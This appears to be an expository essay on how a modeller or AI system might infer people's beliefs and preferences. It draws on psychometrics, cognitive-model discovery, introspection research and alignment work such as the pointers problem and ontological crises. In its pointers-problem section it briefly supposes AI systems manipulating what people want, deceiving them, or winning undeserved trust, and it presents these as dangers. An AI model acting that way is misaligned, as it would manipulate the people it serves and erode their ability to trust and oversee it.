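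These accounts can predict exactly the same observations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hidden condition makes half of Anna's weeks bad. She has insomnia with probability 0.9 in a bad week and 0.1 in a good one. Fatigue has the same probabilities and is independent of insomnia within each kind of week. She then has both symptoms with probability 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41, neither with probability 0.41, and each symptom without the other with probability 0.09. Suppose instead that there is no hidden condition. Anna has insomnia in half of all weeks, and it causes fatigue, raising its probability from 0.18 to 0.82. All four probabilities are the same.

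With only two symptoms this is unsurprising, but the result extends to long questionnaires. Psychologists who assume a hidden cause often use the Rasch model, in which a person whose position on the hidden variable is θ has symptom i with probability

P(symptom i | θ) = logistic(θ − βᵢ),

where βᵢ is higher for rarer symptoms. A more general version multiplies θ − βᵢ by a number that says how closely the symptom follows the hidden variable. *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (2026) points out that such models usually assume that the answers are independent of one another once θ is fixed, which is why researchers can interpret θ as a common cause.

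A common network model comes from the physics of magnets and bears the name of Ernst Ising. Write xᵢ = 1 if symptom i is present and −1 if it is absent. The probability of a whole pattern of symptoms is then

P(x) ∝ exp(Σ τᵢxᵢ + Σ ωᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ),

where τᵢ says how readily symptom i appears by itself and ωᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between symptoms i and j. The second sum covers every pair once.

*Network Psychometrics* (2016) explains that this network is equivalent to certain models with hidden variables. The simplest case is one in which each link is a product, ωᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ. Let s be the sum of all the λᵢxᵢ. Since every xᵢ² equals 1, the part of the formula that contains the links is proportional to exp(s²/2). A standard fact about the bell curve says that

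exp(s²/2) = the average of exp(θs), for θ drawn from a standard normal distribution.

On the left, s² contains a term for every pair of symptoms, so the symptoms are linked. On the right, a hidden variable θ replaces those links, because once θ is fixed, exp(θs) is a product of separate terms, one for each symptom. Links of a different form may require more hidden variables, but ten symptoms never need more than nine.

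The equivalence isn't fully general, because in the translated model people's positions on θ follow a mixture of bell curves, one for each pattern of symptoms. If a psychologist has good reason to think that θ follows a single bell curve, a large enough sample could reveal a difference between the two models. But nobody has measured θ separately, so there is usually little reason to assume this.

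*Three representations of the Ising model* (2016) adds a third possible explanation for correlated symptoms, in which the symptoms have a common effect and the data include only cases where that effect has occurred. Similarly, if someone repeatedly tosses two fair coins and records only the tosses where they match, the recorded results will be perfectly correlated, even though neither coin affects the other and nothing else affects both.

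Treatment can distinguish between accounts when observation can't. Suppose a pill ends Anna's insomnia and has no other direct effect. If a hidden condition causes both her insomnia and her fatigue, she will still be tired in half of all weeks. If the insomnia causes the fatigue, as in the network account, she will be tired in only 18% of them. A treatment for the hidden condition would help with both symptoms, but under the network account there is no such condition to treat.

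Real sleeping pills are a less clean test, because many of them also cause drowsiness. The person can also have both mechanisms at once, with a hidden condition that bad sleep makes worse. Treating the insomnia in different ways, such as with a pill, a quieter bedroom and a later start at work, would help. If her fatigue improves under all of them, the link from sleep to fatigue becomes much more credible. Researchers can also treat the fatigue and see whether her sleep improves, since many networks have links that run both ways. If the improvement lasts after a treatment ends, that would suggest the symptoms had been keeping one another going, while an immediate relapse would suggest a cause that the treatment had not affected.

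### Variables found by programs

In all of these disputes, people proposed the variables. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, instead trained very small neural networks to predict an individual's choices, then looked at what the networks had stored. A recurrent network keeps numbers from one trial to the next and updates them after each choice and its outcome. These networks often kept only one to four numbers, so each could serve as a candidate internal variable.

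One task gave monkeys two options, one rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%. At some point in each block of trials, the reward rates switched without warning. Other tasks, for rats and mice, added an intermediate step in which each option usually led to one place and occasionally to another. The researchers compared the networks with more than 30 existing models designed by hand by psychologists. They tested every model on trials that weren't used to train it.

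The networks predicted the animals' choices better than all the existing models, including those with the same number of changing variables. Two units were enough for the monkeys' task and four for the hardest mouse task, and larger networks did no better. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvements were small. A network with one or two units also has 40 to 80 adjustable settings, compared with 2 to 10 in a typical hand-made model. Testing on unseen trials guards against networks that only memorise their training data. The researchers also simulated animals whose variables they already knew, and the best network for each had as many units as the animal had variables.

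The discovered variables were recognisable but sometimes behaved unexpectedly. In a one-unit network trained on a monkey's choices, the single number represented how strongly the monkey preferred one option over the other. When a choice brought no reward, the preference moved towards indifference, whereas a perfect Bayesian reasoner would have treated the failure as evidence for the other option. How fast the preference changed also depended on how strong it already was, which the existing models had left out.

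With two units, the network had something like a value for each option. After an unrewarded choice, the chosen option's value drifted towards the other's, whereas psychologists had usually assumed that such values fade towards zero. When Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to an older model, the model predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the network did, so the network had helped them find a specific mistake in a model that people could understand.

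The number of variables is better established than what each one represents. In the two-unit network, the researchers had connected each unit to one of the options, which is partly why the units look like option values. Rewriting the network in terms of the sum and difference of the two numbers, as with the action values in the striatum, would leave its predicted choices unchanged. Even the number of variables depends on the type of network, since a single number with enough decimal places could store two.

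Human data posed a different problem, because psychological experiments often have many participants but few choices from each. The study's three human tasks had about 900 to 2,000 participants each but only 150 to 200 trials per person. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large network on everyone's data, then trained a small network for each person to reproduce the large network's predictions for that person. When they tested this method on data from a mouse, the small network needed only about 350 trials to outperform the best older model, compared with about 3,000 when trained without the large network. Human choices needed more variables, and networks with 5 to 20 units predicted them best. The results for any one person need a little caution, because they partly reflect what was typical of the other participants.

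Another approach tries to make the networks separate their variables. In *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs* (2023), Kevin Miller and colleagues add a penalty for every bit of information that a network carries from one trial to the next or uses to update a variable. This penalty can favor one rotated description over another. If an animal changes only its value for the option it has just tried, a network that stores two option values has to change one number after each trial. Storing their sum and difference instead would mean changing both numbers, which increases the penalty. With simulated animals, the method recovered the form of the models that had produced the choices. With real rats, it produced simple models that researchers could interpret. The method still assumes that brains keep their variables in the form that requires the least information to update.

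In 2025, Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues used a language model to write short programs that predict choices. Their system scores the programs on data and asks the language model to improve the best ones. The resulting programs predicted the choices of humans, rats and fruit flies in similar reward-learning tasks better than the best existing models did. A program is easier to read than a neural network, and its variables can have names such as "value" or "habit". But the language model chooses those names, and renaming "habit" as "preference" would not change the program's score.

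AutoToM, the program that reasoned about Kavya and her roses, chooses variables separately for each question. Zhang and colleagues also designed it to pick out the moments in a story that matter and to generate candidate beliefs and goals for each story instead of using a fixed list.

AutoToM's standard for adding a variable is fairly lenient. The penalty is 0.02 per variable, so an addition is accepted if it moves a two-way answer from 50:50 to 60:40, which reduces the entropy from 0.693 to 0.673. An irrelevant variable that happened to shift the answer this much would pass. Ji-An's test was stricter, because an extra unit counted as useful only if it helped the network predict new choices better. The lenient standard may be acceptable for a short story with few clues, but someone who watches a person for months can use the stricter one.

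Good predictions also don't show that a variable exists in the brain. Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) partly tested this in *Setting up for failure* by training networks to reproduce people's and animals' characteristic errors in a task as well as their correct answers. Many mechanisms can produce correct answers, but fewer produce the same mistakes. The networks' internal activity matched qualitative features of neural recordings from macaques, which the researchers had not used for training. But those features were already known, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction of something nobody had yet observed.

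### Prediction without named variables

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a large language model trained further on descriptions of psychological experiments and the choices people made in them. *The AI interviewer* reports that the training data contained more than 10 million choices from 160 experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than existing cognitive models did, and it also worked when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story or structure. Unlike the tiny networks, however, it has no small set of variables to inspect.

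Centaur's critics accept that it predicts well but dispute what this means. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism by which people reach their choices. The paper adds that Centaur would probably predict any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that have nothing to do with minds. If so, its success with human choices is not evidence that it works as a human does. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that comparing outputs alone would give the same score to a system that thinks and one that doesn't. The claim that Centaur resembles human cognition therefore relies on functionalism, the view that what matters about a mind is what it does, not what it is made of. The paper argues that Centaur's supporters have assumed this view without defending it, and that artificial networks resemble brains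 too loosely to support their claim.

These objections are right about explanation, but a model like Centaur can still help someone choose variables. If it predicts a person's choices much better than a model with a belief and a preference, the smaller model has probably left something out, and the choices that only Centaur gets right are a good place to look for what is missing. Binz and colleagues used it in roughly this way to improve a simple model of how people choose between products. This comparison could have helped Clara's first modeller only if the data included mornings when she learned that café A was open, because his forecasts for all other mornings were already as good as anyone's.

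A much better Centaur could also replace some experiments. It could predict what Clara would do if she knew that A was open, or if she were in a town where she had no habits, without disturbing her. Its predictions would be less reliable the further the situation was from its training data. Even if it predicted her behavior correctly in every situation, it would give only her policy, which doesn't determine what she wants.

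## Can people's own concepts of mind supply the variables?

A language model that writes a program to predict someone's choices may name one of its variables "habit", a word people already use about one another. Stuart Armstrong proposes using people's concepts as well as their words, so that a model of a person takes its variables from the judgements people make every day about themselves and each other. These judgements tend to agree. For example, most people can tell when somebody is angry, and most think that being drunk makes a person less rational.

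*Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* calls the raw material "model fragments", because people seldom have a complete model of anyone in mind. They think "he's being silly" and forget it a moment later. Some fragments are about rewards ("I want chocolate now") and some are about rationality ("I'm irrational around them"). Others compare actions or outcomes, such as a judgment that the second prize is better than the first. A fragment can also express surprise that friends have moved to France, or assess one person's action from another person's point of view.

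Fragments contain information that behaviour lacks about whether an action came from a person's reward function or his planner. Suppose a man eats a whole box of chocolates. "I want chocolate now" attributes the eating to his reward function, and "he's being silly" attributes it to his planner. If he says the first while opening the box and the second about himself near the bottom, the remarks suggest roughly when he stopped wanting the chocolate and started making a mistake. Fragments can also contradict each other. Armstrong leaves contradictions to a later stage, and he is reluctant to discard any fragment. If the person's considered views would overrule one, he would give it very little weight.

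### Three ways to reach a fragment

The most direct way to find a person's concepts of mind is to look at the model inside their head. Armstrong takes this approach in *Finding the variables*, where he advises looking for brain states that correspond to names people use, such as "feeling hot". But he has conceded that using neuroscience to read such models is still close to science fiction.

Regret and surprise offer a second way, because people feel them when things turn out differently from what their model predicted. If Nadia is dismayed to unpack a blue coat, her model probably predicted a green one.

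The third way is to treat some statements as privileged, meaning that the modeller takes them as roughly true reports of the person's model. Armstrong would trust what a sober, relaxed person confides to an impersonal computer more than what a worker with an insecure job says on stage in front of the whole office.

The second and third ways need only behaviour, once somebody has decided what counts as regret and which settings make people honest. People decide these things using their own understanding of minds, so the method relies on the knowledge it is meant to extract. Armstrong accepts this. He thinks "human values" don't exist in the world for a learner to find, but the values people attribute to each other do.

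A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* saw a danger in copying people's judgements of what someone wants. Suppose everyone thinks that Ruth wants one thing, but with more time and information they would conclude that she wants another. A system that copies their present judgement will be wrong about her. To do better, it would also have to learn how the people judging her are limited, which is the original problem applied to them instead of Ruth.

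### Removing bad labels one at a time

The judgements can enter a human model as structural assumptions. Suppose a stranger pushes in front of Martin in a bakery queue, and Martin goes red and shouts. An investigator with white-box access finds three parts in him. Part 1 changes from second to second with what he sees. Part 2 has hardly changed in years. Part 3 receives signals from both and controls his voice. The table applies some of Armstrong's example assumptions to the ways of labelling these parts.

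| Labelling | What it implies about Martin | Assumption that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Part 3 is his beliefs and part 1 selects his actions | His voice is under the control of his beliefs alone | Beliefs and preferences feed into the part that selects actions |
| Part 1 is his preferences and part 2 his beliefs | He wants something new every second and almost never learns anything | Preferences change more slowly than beliefs |
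| Part 2 is his preferences, with the sign reversed | He likes it when people push in | Red faces and shouting signal anger |
| Parts 1 and 2 only relay signals, and part 3 does the rest | He wants nothing | People are at least weakly rational |
| His preferences cover nearly everything in him | He wanted to shout, and he always wants what he does | This particular behaviour shows a bias |

Some of these exclusions are weaker than they look. The second is only a tendency, with many exceptions. Martin's wish for a bun can come and go within an hour, while his belief that Paris is in France has lasted since childhood. The third also requires assuming that people get angry about things they don't want. The last shows only that Martin made one mistake, so an observer could still claim that he wanted everything else he ever did. Armstrong suggests adding more assumptions, such as that sudden changes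 in preferences tend to come with personal crises, until the concept of a preference is so detailed that only clear cases fit it.

A modeller might replace many particular assumptions with one general one. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming that people are "resource-rational", meaning that their errors come from sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. On this view, a habit saves the effort of planning. The assumption makes the anti-greedy planner much less plausible, because finding the worst option every time takes as much thought as finding the best. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim only that the assumption may avoid the problem that makes a preference for simplicity fail. It would also mislead a modeller about any error that saves the person no time, memory or attention.

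### Few assumptions or many?

In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a program given a handful of labelled examples can sort the rest of human psychology into beliefs, preferences and biases much as people would. Researchers might tell it that the anchoring effect, in which an irrelevant number influences what people will pay, is a bias, and that people often fail to think of actions they have never seen before. In the pessimistic scenario, beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that even many examples don't separate them. Armstrong points out that racial bias, hindsight bias and the illusion of control have little in common with anchoring or with each other, and that some biases may resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases. For example, a landlord who turns away tenants of one race may be misjudging how reliably they will pay, or he may not want them as neighbours.

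An experiment could help show which scenario is closer to the truth. Researchers could label examples of anchoring and hindsight bias, then see how the program classifies examples of the illusion of control, which it has no labels for. If its classifications match people's on unlabelled kinds of error, that favours the optimistic scenario. The pessimistic scenario is more likely if every kind needs its own labels, or if the results change with the examples the program starts from.

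A commenter proposed using fewer labels by comparing people's actions with what they approve of. For example, people discount the future more in what they do than in what they approve of. If a person's beliefs and preferences are the same in both cases, the difference must come from bias. Racial bias may show up the same way, since the landlord may condemn a practice he follows himself. However, approval has biases of its own, such as a wish to look good, so somebody still has to decide whether a person's actions or approval are closer to what the person wants.

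### A mind without these concepts

Armstrong imagines an alien getting that decision wrong. The alien's species is sincere when speaking in public and with strong emotion, and she concludes that humans are the same. She finds plenty of support for this, such as the way humans praise powerful people in public and mock them in private. Since they also obey those people, she takes the praise to be sincere.

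If someone calmly explains her mistake in private, she discounts the explanation because it is calm and private. If people then decide to shout it from a platform, she notices that they planned the outburst in private and adds a rule that planned outbursts are insincere. This rule is correct, but it makes her misunderstanding harder to fix. Armstrong concludes that one species might need much stronger assumptions than it expects to interpret another, and that an AI system might need them to interpret people.

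One reader replied with a story about a new factory worker who follows a colleague who keeps saying that the big machine is "flooping". When it floops, the machine usually makes a particular noise and usually has a loose belt, but neither sign is certain. After enough cases, the worker knows what flooping is, apart from some edge cases that the colleague couldn't settle either. Aliens could learn "wants to take a walk" in the same way, then "wants to braid her hair", and eventually "wants".

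This is a good answer as long as the learner accepts the labels. Armstrong's alien treats what people tell her as more behaviour to interpret, but the developer of an AI system can train it to agree with the labels. Edge cases are more worrying. They are tolerable in a factory, but a powerful system looking for unusual ways to satisfy someone may reach them often. The labels are also limited to what the people who supply them know.

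### Do people share a map of mental states?

Brain scans give some evidence that people organise mental states in similar ways. Tamir, Thornton and colleagues (2015), in *Neural evidence that three dimensions organize mental state representation*, asked which dimensions people use to represent other people's mental states. According to Thornton's *Pop summary of Tamir, Thornton, Contreras & Mitchell (2016) PNAS*, online participants rated 166 mental states on 16 scales from existing theories, and the researchers condensed the scales into four uncorrelated dimensions: rationality (as opposed to emotion), social impact (how intense and social a state is), valence (how pleasant it is) and "human mind" (how purely mental and uniquely human it is).

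Other participants then saw the names of 60 states, 16 times each, while in a brain scanner. For "embarrassment", for example, they decided whether forgetting someone's name or snorting with laughter would embarrass another person more. If the brain uses a dimension, states that are close together on it should produce similar patterns of activity. This held for rationality, social impact and valence, but not significantly for "human mind". After statistical corrections, the first three accounted for about 47% of the variation in how the brain represented the states.

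A follow-up, *People represent mental states in terms of rationality*, pooled four scanning studies and put the figure at over 80% of the reliable variation. According to Thornton, the three dimensions did best out of 58 candidates and also predicted how similar the names of states are in ordinary text. *The representational structure of mental states generalizes across target people* found stable patterns whether participants considered themselves, a friend or a distant person. *People represent their own mental states more distinctly than those of others* reports that people seem to see their own states as slightly more distinct from one another than other people's, but the difference between self and others explained only about 0.2% of the variation in its similarity ratings. *Brain-wide representation of social knowledge*, by another team, found a different number of dimensions, including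 one for social desirability that may be related to social impact.

All this evidence supports Armstrong's claim that people interpret each other in similar ways. But it is evidence about how observers think, and observers could share a mistaken theory. The dimensions also describe only the kind of state a person is in. "Clara believes that café A is closed" and "Clara believes that café A is open" both describe beliefs, so a map of kinds of state would put them in the same place, but a helper needs to know which belief Clara holds.

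### Do people know their own minds?

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers picked the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. When the experimenters asked why, the shoppers talked about the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned position.

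The result can be interpreted in more than one way. *Stranger than Fiction* points out that a pair's position may have made it stand out and look brighter, in which case a shopper who mentioned its brightness reported her reason correctly, even though the pair was no brighter than the others. Another shopper might have taken "why?" as a request to justify her choice rather than to recall what caused it. Nisbett and Wilson were also less sceptical than their reputation suggests, since they doubted only whether people know the causes of what they do. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* quotes them as saying that people know their own sensations, emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do.

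Choice blindness seems to threaten even the more modest kind of self-knowledge. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces was more attractive, sometimes secretly swapped the photographs, and then asked them to explain their choice. People objected in only 13% of the swapped trials, and in the rest of those trials they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect, but its size varies a great deal. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports that participants in Singapore noticed 16.9% of swaps at the time. Believing that they had chosen a face made them like it more, but only for minutes. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about 10% of adolescents objected at the time, and over half said afterwards that they had noticed.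 In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants detected 40.5% of the 264 changes that researchers made to their answers on a rating scale. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% between sad ones, including swaps they reported only later.

The gap between noticing at the time and saying so later suggests that some people notice a swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this by measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise. They showed 64 participants pairs of pictures and sometimes presented the rejected one as the participant's choice. Pupils widened after swaps whether or not the participant reported them. The researchers consider this conclusive evidence that people detect swaps without mentioning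 them. That may be too strong, because a person's pupils could respond to a swap without the person being aware of it, and in the first experiment only 11 participants provided data on swaps that they never reported. But the result makes the original 13% a poor measure of how well people know what they chose.

It also illustrates Armstrong's second way of reaching a fragment. The participants' statements suggested they had no stable preference between the pictures, but their surprise suggested they remembered one. A modeller who relied only on privileged statements would have recorded the wrong choice.

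People's reports about causes have also been more accurate in more recent work. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, people made choices such as which home to rent and then reported how they had chosen. They were more accurate than observers, although the observers also did well. The people choosing may have looked inward, or they may have inferred the answer from what they knew about themselves ("I'm the kind of person who would hate a small home"). To separate these explanations, *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* suggests training people in something unrelated, such as mindfulness meditation. If their reports then became more accurate, better theories about their choices would probably not be the cause.

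For a modeller, "I want chocolate now" is better evidence than "I chose this one because it's darker". Armstrong describes a harder case, in which someone has an accurate gut feeling about trustworthiness but barely uses it. Suppose Nadia has a bad feeling about a builder, but says that she trusts him and pays him a deposit. Her statement and her payment both suggest trust. If he disappears with the money and she is hardly surprised, her own model of him probably included the doubt. If she is astonished, the feeling looks more like an input that never affected her judgement. If her reaction is somewhere in between, there may be no definite answer to whether she trusted him in the ordinary sense, and asking her won't produce one.

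### Have language models learned the concepts?

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019) predicted that an AI system wouldn't acquire people's concepts just by learning to predict sensory data and human text, because with enough resources it would predict better by describing the world at a finer level than people do. Someone who wants to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, but a system that had recorded the wish for health as a list of facts about organs would try to prevent the change. One commenter answered that human brains also encode the world differently from each other, and visitors to a foreign country still learn what people there value.

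Language models are a partial test. Their developers train them mainly to predict text, and people write about wants and beliefs much more often than about the neurons involved. False-belief stories are a common check for the concept of belief. In one, Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard, someone moves it to a green one while he is out, and the question is where he will look.

Scores on such stories depend heavily on the test. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) cites a study by Michal Kosinski in which GPT-3.5 got 93% right, about the level of a nine-year-old. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes 40 stories that Kosinski had an assistant write from scratch, so that no model could have memorised them. GPT-4, a stronger model, did only as well as a six-year-old on these stories. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made small changes to stories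 that removed the false belief. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", so a person who can't see inside expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often still answered that the person believed it held chocolate.

Those models are now old, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026), an overview, reports that the best current ones match people on many such tests and can still fail when the format changes slightly. It also distinguishes stating what someone believes from acting on that information. A model might correctly say that Clara thinks café A is closed, and then plan to meet her by waiting there.

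Failures like these don't necessarily mean that a model lacks the concept. *Understanding Large Language Models* cites a finding that many errors on altered stories come from a poor grasp of the physical situation, such as what a person can see through a transparent bag. There is also some evidence from inside the models. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study in which Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes on two fairly small models and could read the character's belief separately from the true state of the world. As with any probe, this doesn't show that the model uses the information. Even so, a modeller now seems to have access to something close to the ordinary concept of a belief, and can ask a language model to suggest variables, as AutoToM does, or to label thousands of examples.

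A language model trained on human text also learns people's mistakes. If shoppers and observers both wrongly believe that people choose stockings for their quality, the model will probably learn that belief too, and its agreement with them will look like confirmation.

### Are preferences too thin?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead object that "preference" is a poor choice among people's concepts. It is a thin concept, meaning that it conveys that one option is better than another but not why. People's reasons use thick concepts, such as honesty, beauty and health, which both describe and evaluate a thing.

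Suppose a friend asks Ruth what she thinks of his novel. On Monday, before he sends it to publishers, she tells him the middle drags. At his birthday party on Saturday, she says she loved it. A model with a single preference between frankness and flattery has to treat one answer as an error or conclude that her preference changed during the week. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose three stages. Ruth evaluates each possible answer separately for honesty and kindness, weighs the two against each other based on the occasion, and then decides what to say. A modeller who knows how the occasion affects that weighing can predict what she will say if he asks on the day he signs a contract.

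The weighing may also fail to rank the options. A person who must choose between a democracy where she risks poverty and a rich country without political freedom may think that neither is better, but also that they are not equally good. An ordinary utility function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

A defender of preference variables could reply that honesty and kindness can be inputs to a utility function, with weights that depend on the occasion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that this still assumes the values can always be traded off. They add that applying a concept like helpfulness requires working out what the other person is trying to do, not just reading off a feature. But they accept that learning a reward function can suit narrow tasks where people are willing to make such trade-offs. For example, a preference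 is enough for someone who only wants to know which tea to buy for Ruth.

Richer concepts add quantities to infer, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that more expressive models of what people want are generally harder to identify from their choices. They suggest using language models to supply the meanings of thick concepts within a more structured model of how people decide. But thick concepts may be harder to mislabel. An investigator can swap "wants" and "dreads" throughout a model of Ruth and reverse its planner so that it predicts the same actions, and her behavior won't reveal the swap. If he swaps "honest" and "dishonest", he has to say that she lied when she told her friend about the middle of the book, and anyone who knows what she thought of it can correct him.

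## Can a person's variables be translated into another mind's model of the world?

Suppose a modeller has correctly labelled all of Anna's beliefs and preferences, including a preference that her grandmother's ghost be at peace. An AI system designed to help her has to find the ghost in its own model of the world, which contains no ghosts.

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that people care about the true values of latent variables in their own models, and that those models can be wrong about what exists. His example is the happiness of ghosts. A helper that uses Anna's model will share her mistakes, but a better model may not define some of what she cares about.

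Asking the person to judge the results doesn't avoid the translation problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world a genocide is under way in a distant country, but none of the pictures show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as the rest. If a picture includes a news report about mass graves, the person ranks the world lower, and the AI may conclude that the person objects to news reports of genocide rather than to genocide itself. Ranking the AI's actions instead of worlds is no easier, because the person would have to foresee everything the actions lead to. Some actions might not fit the person's model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit anyone's model in the Middle Ages.

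### People Anna will never meet

These failures might seem to come from human weakness. Wentworth therefore considers a person who reasons perfectly, updating her beliefs by Bayes' rule and always choosing the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose Anna is such a person and that her utility is

u = N + bS,

where N is how well life goes for the people near her, S is the happiness of the people on an island she will never visit or affect, and b is how much she cares about them. When she compares two actions, the term bS has the same expected value for both, so it cancels. She behaves in the same way whether b is 1, 0 or −1. A helper that can affect the island needs to know b, and no record of her choices will reveal it. She could say that she wishes the islanders well, but a modeller who believes her is assuming that she is sincere.

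Even if we knew b, we would still need to work out what S is. Anna has never thought about most of the islanders, and her model includes only a general concept of a person who can be happy or unhappy. The helper's model might describe the same people as cells and chemicals. Someone has to say which states of those cells count as happiness, and Anna's perfect reasoning doesn't help, because her concept of happiness doesn't refer to cells.

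### Five problems with one name

Readers interpreted the pointers problem in several ways. In January 2021 Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, distinguished five of these interpretations in a follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*. The table applies each one to Anna's wish for the islanders to be happy.

| Problem | What it means for Anna |
|---|---|
| Amplified values | She can't examine every islander's life, so somebody must say what it would mean for her to judge better than she can |
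| Compressed pointers | Nobody can write out all her values, so a short instruction has to lead the system to them |
| Identifiability | Her behaviour fits many values of b |
| Ontology mismatch | The system's model may have no variable for happiness |
| Manipulation | The system may find it easier to change what she wants than to help the islanders |

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about identifiability. Demski thinks Wentworth was mainly describing the ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of things a model treats as existing.

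His own example of a mismatch uses the network account of depression. Suppose people could only think of depression as a single hidden condition, and wanted to be rid of it, while an AI's model contained the linked symptoms but no such condition. The AI shouldn't try to convince people that they are cured. It also shouldn't switch to their cruder model, because that would make it worse at treating them.

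Wentworth suggests translating between the two models as faithfully as possible. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and that a system should then notice the failure instead of acting on the least bad one. He would start from what the person believes about the AI. Just as someone can think that a psychiatrist with a Nobel Prize for work on depression judges it better than they do, they could believe that the AI's estimates follow the truth about depression more closely than their own. The estimates have to follow the truth as the person conceives of it, not the person's opinion, because an AI that aimed to match the opinion could succeed by deceiving the person.

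This leaves the person to decide what counts as a better model of the things they care about. It also relies on the person's trust being well placed, and a persuasive system could win trust it doesn't deserve.

### When the person's own variables stop fitting

People can also face this mismatch within themselves when their beliefs change. If Anna stops believing in ghosts and drops the subject, the AI has little to worry about, so Demski supposes instead that nearly everyone she knows tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors. This is their reason for being honest, working hard and not murdering relatives. If Anna then learned that there are no ghosts, she might keep all those values and drop the explanation. She might drop everything she had justified by ghosts and keep valuing physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or she might try to work out which values she would have had anyway.

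A good enough model of Anna could predict which of these she would do. But she may not trust her reaction in advance, and may want help thinking it through first. A helper that treats the predicted reaction as her true values would then go against her wishes.

De Blanc (2011) introduced the term "ontological crisis" for such cases in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. In his example, an agent's goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When the agent replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all, the goal no longer determines what it should do.

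De Blanc tried a mechanical remedy on a much smaller case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

De Blanc's program looked for a translation φ from the new places to the old ones, and another translation back. It adjusted both until each model, using the translations, could predict as well as possible what the other model predicted about movements and sights. The measure of error was the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best result from ten runs was roughly this:

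| Place in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the old model | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, equally likely | 3 | 4 |

A new place is worth the average value of the old places it translates into, so the right-hand end is worth 1 and everywhere else is worth 0. The agent goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

The example is easy because the agent can see the end of the corridor it wants to reach. Suppose it had wanted the third of the four places, which looks just like the second. By the same table, the fourth place is now worth 1 and the middle place about 0.5, so the agent goes to the fourth, which is next to the right-hand end, as the third place used to be. But the agent might have wanted to be two steps from the left-hand end, and then it should go to the middle. The old model can't distinguish these goals, because in a corridor of four places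 both describe the same place. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite list of states, and it would take too much computation for large ones.

In 2020, Armstrong described the wider problem, which he calls "model splintering". It occurs when the model or the world changes and the features that someone used to define a preference no longer occur together. Clara wants café A to stay open. To her, "open" has meant both that she can sit there and that she can buy its coffee, and she has never needed to choose between the two. If A closes its doors and keeps selling coffee through a delivery app, her model may predict everything that happens without determining whether A is open.

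### Variables that two models must share

Some variables can be translated from one model of the world into another. Wentworth points out that even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice the pattern that people call "tree", because examining one tree tells you about others. Five years later, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) formalized this observation in *Natural Latents* with a theorem about when one modeller's variable must have a counterpart in another's.

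Suppose two modellers, Priya and Tom, study the same two pieces of data, X₁ and X₂. Priya explains the data with a latent variable Λ, and Tom with a latent variable M. The theorem has three conditions.

- Agreement on observables: both models assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: the latent variable accounts for everything that links the two pieces of data, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ), and likewise for M.
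- Redundancy: either piece of data is enough to work out the latent variable, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Suppose Priya and Tom agree on observables, and her variable Λ and his variable M both satisfy mediation. By the theorem, Priya can then be certain that Λ is a function of M, whatever M Tom has chosen, if and only if Λ is a natural latent.

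To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose Tom tells Priya the value of M. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. By redundancy, both are copies of Λ, so they are always equal. If Λ could still be, for example, 0 or 1 with equal probability, two independent copies would differ half the time, but these never differ. So the value of M determines the value of Λ.

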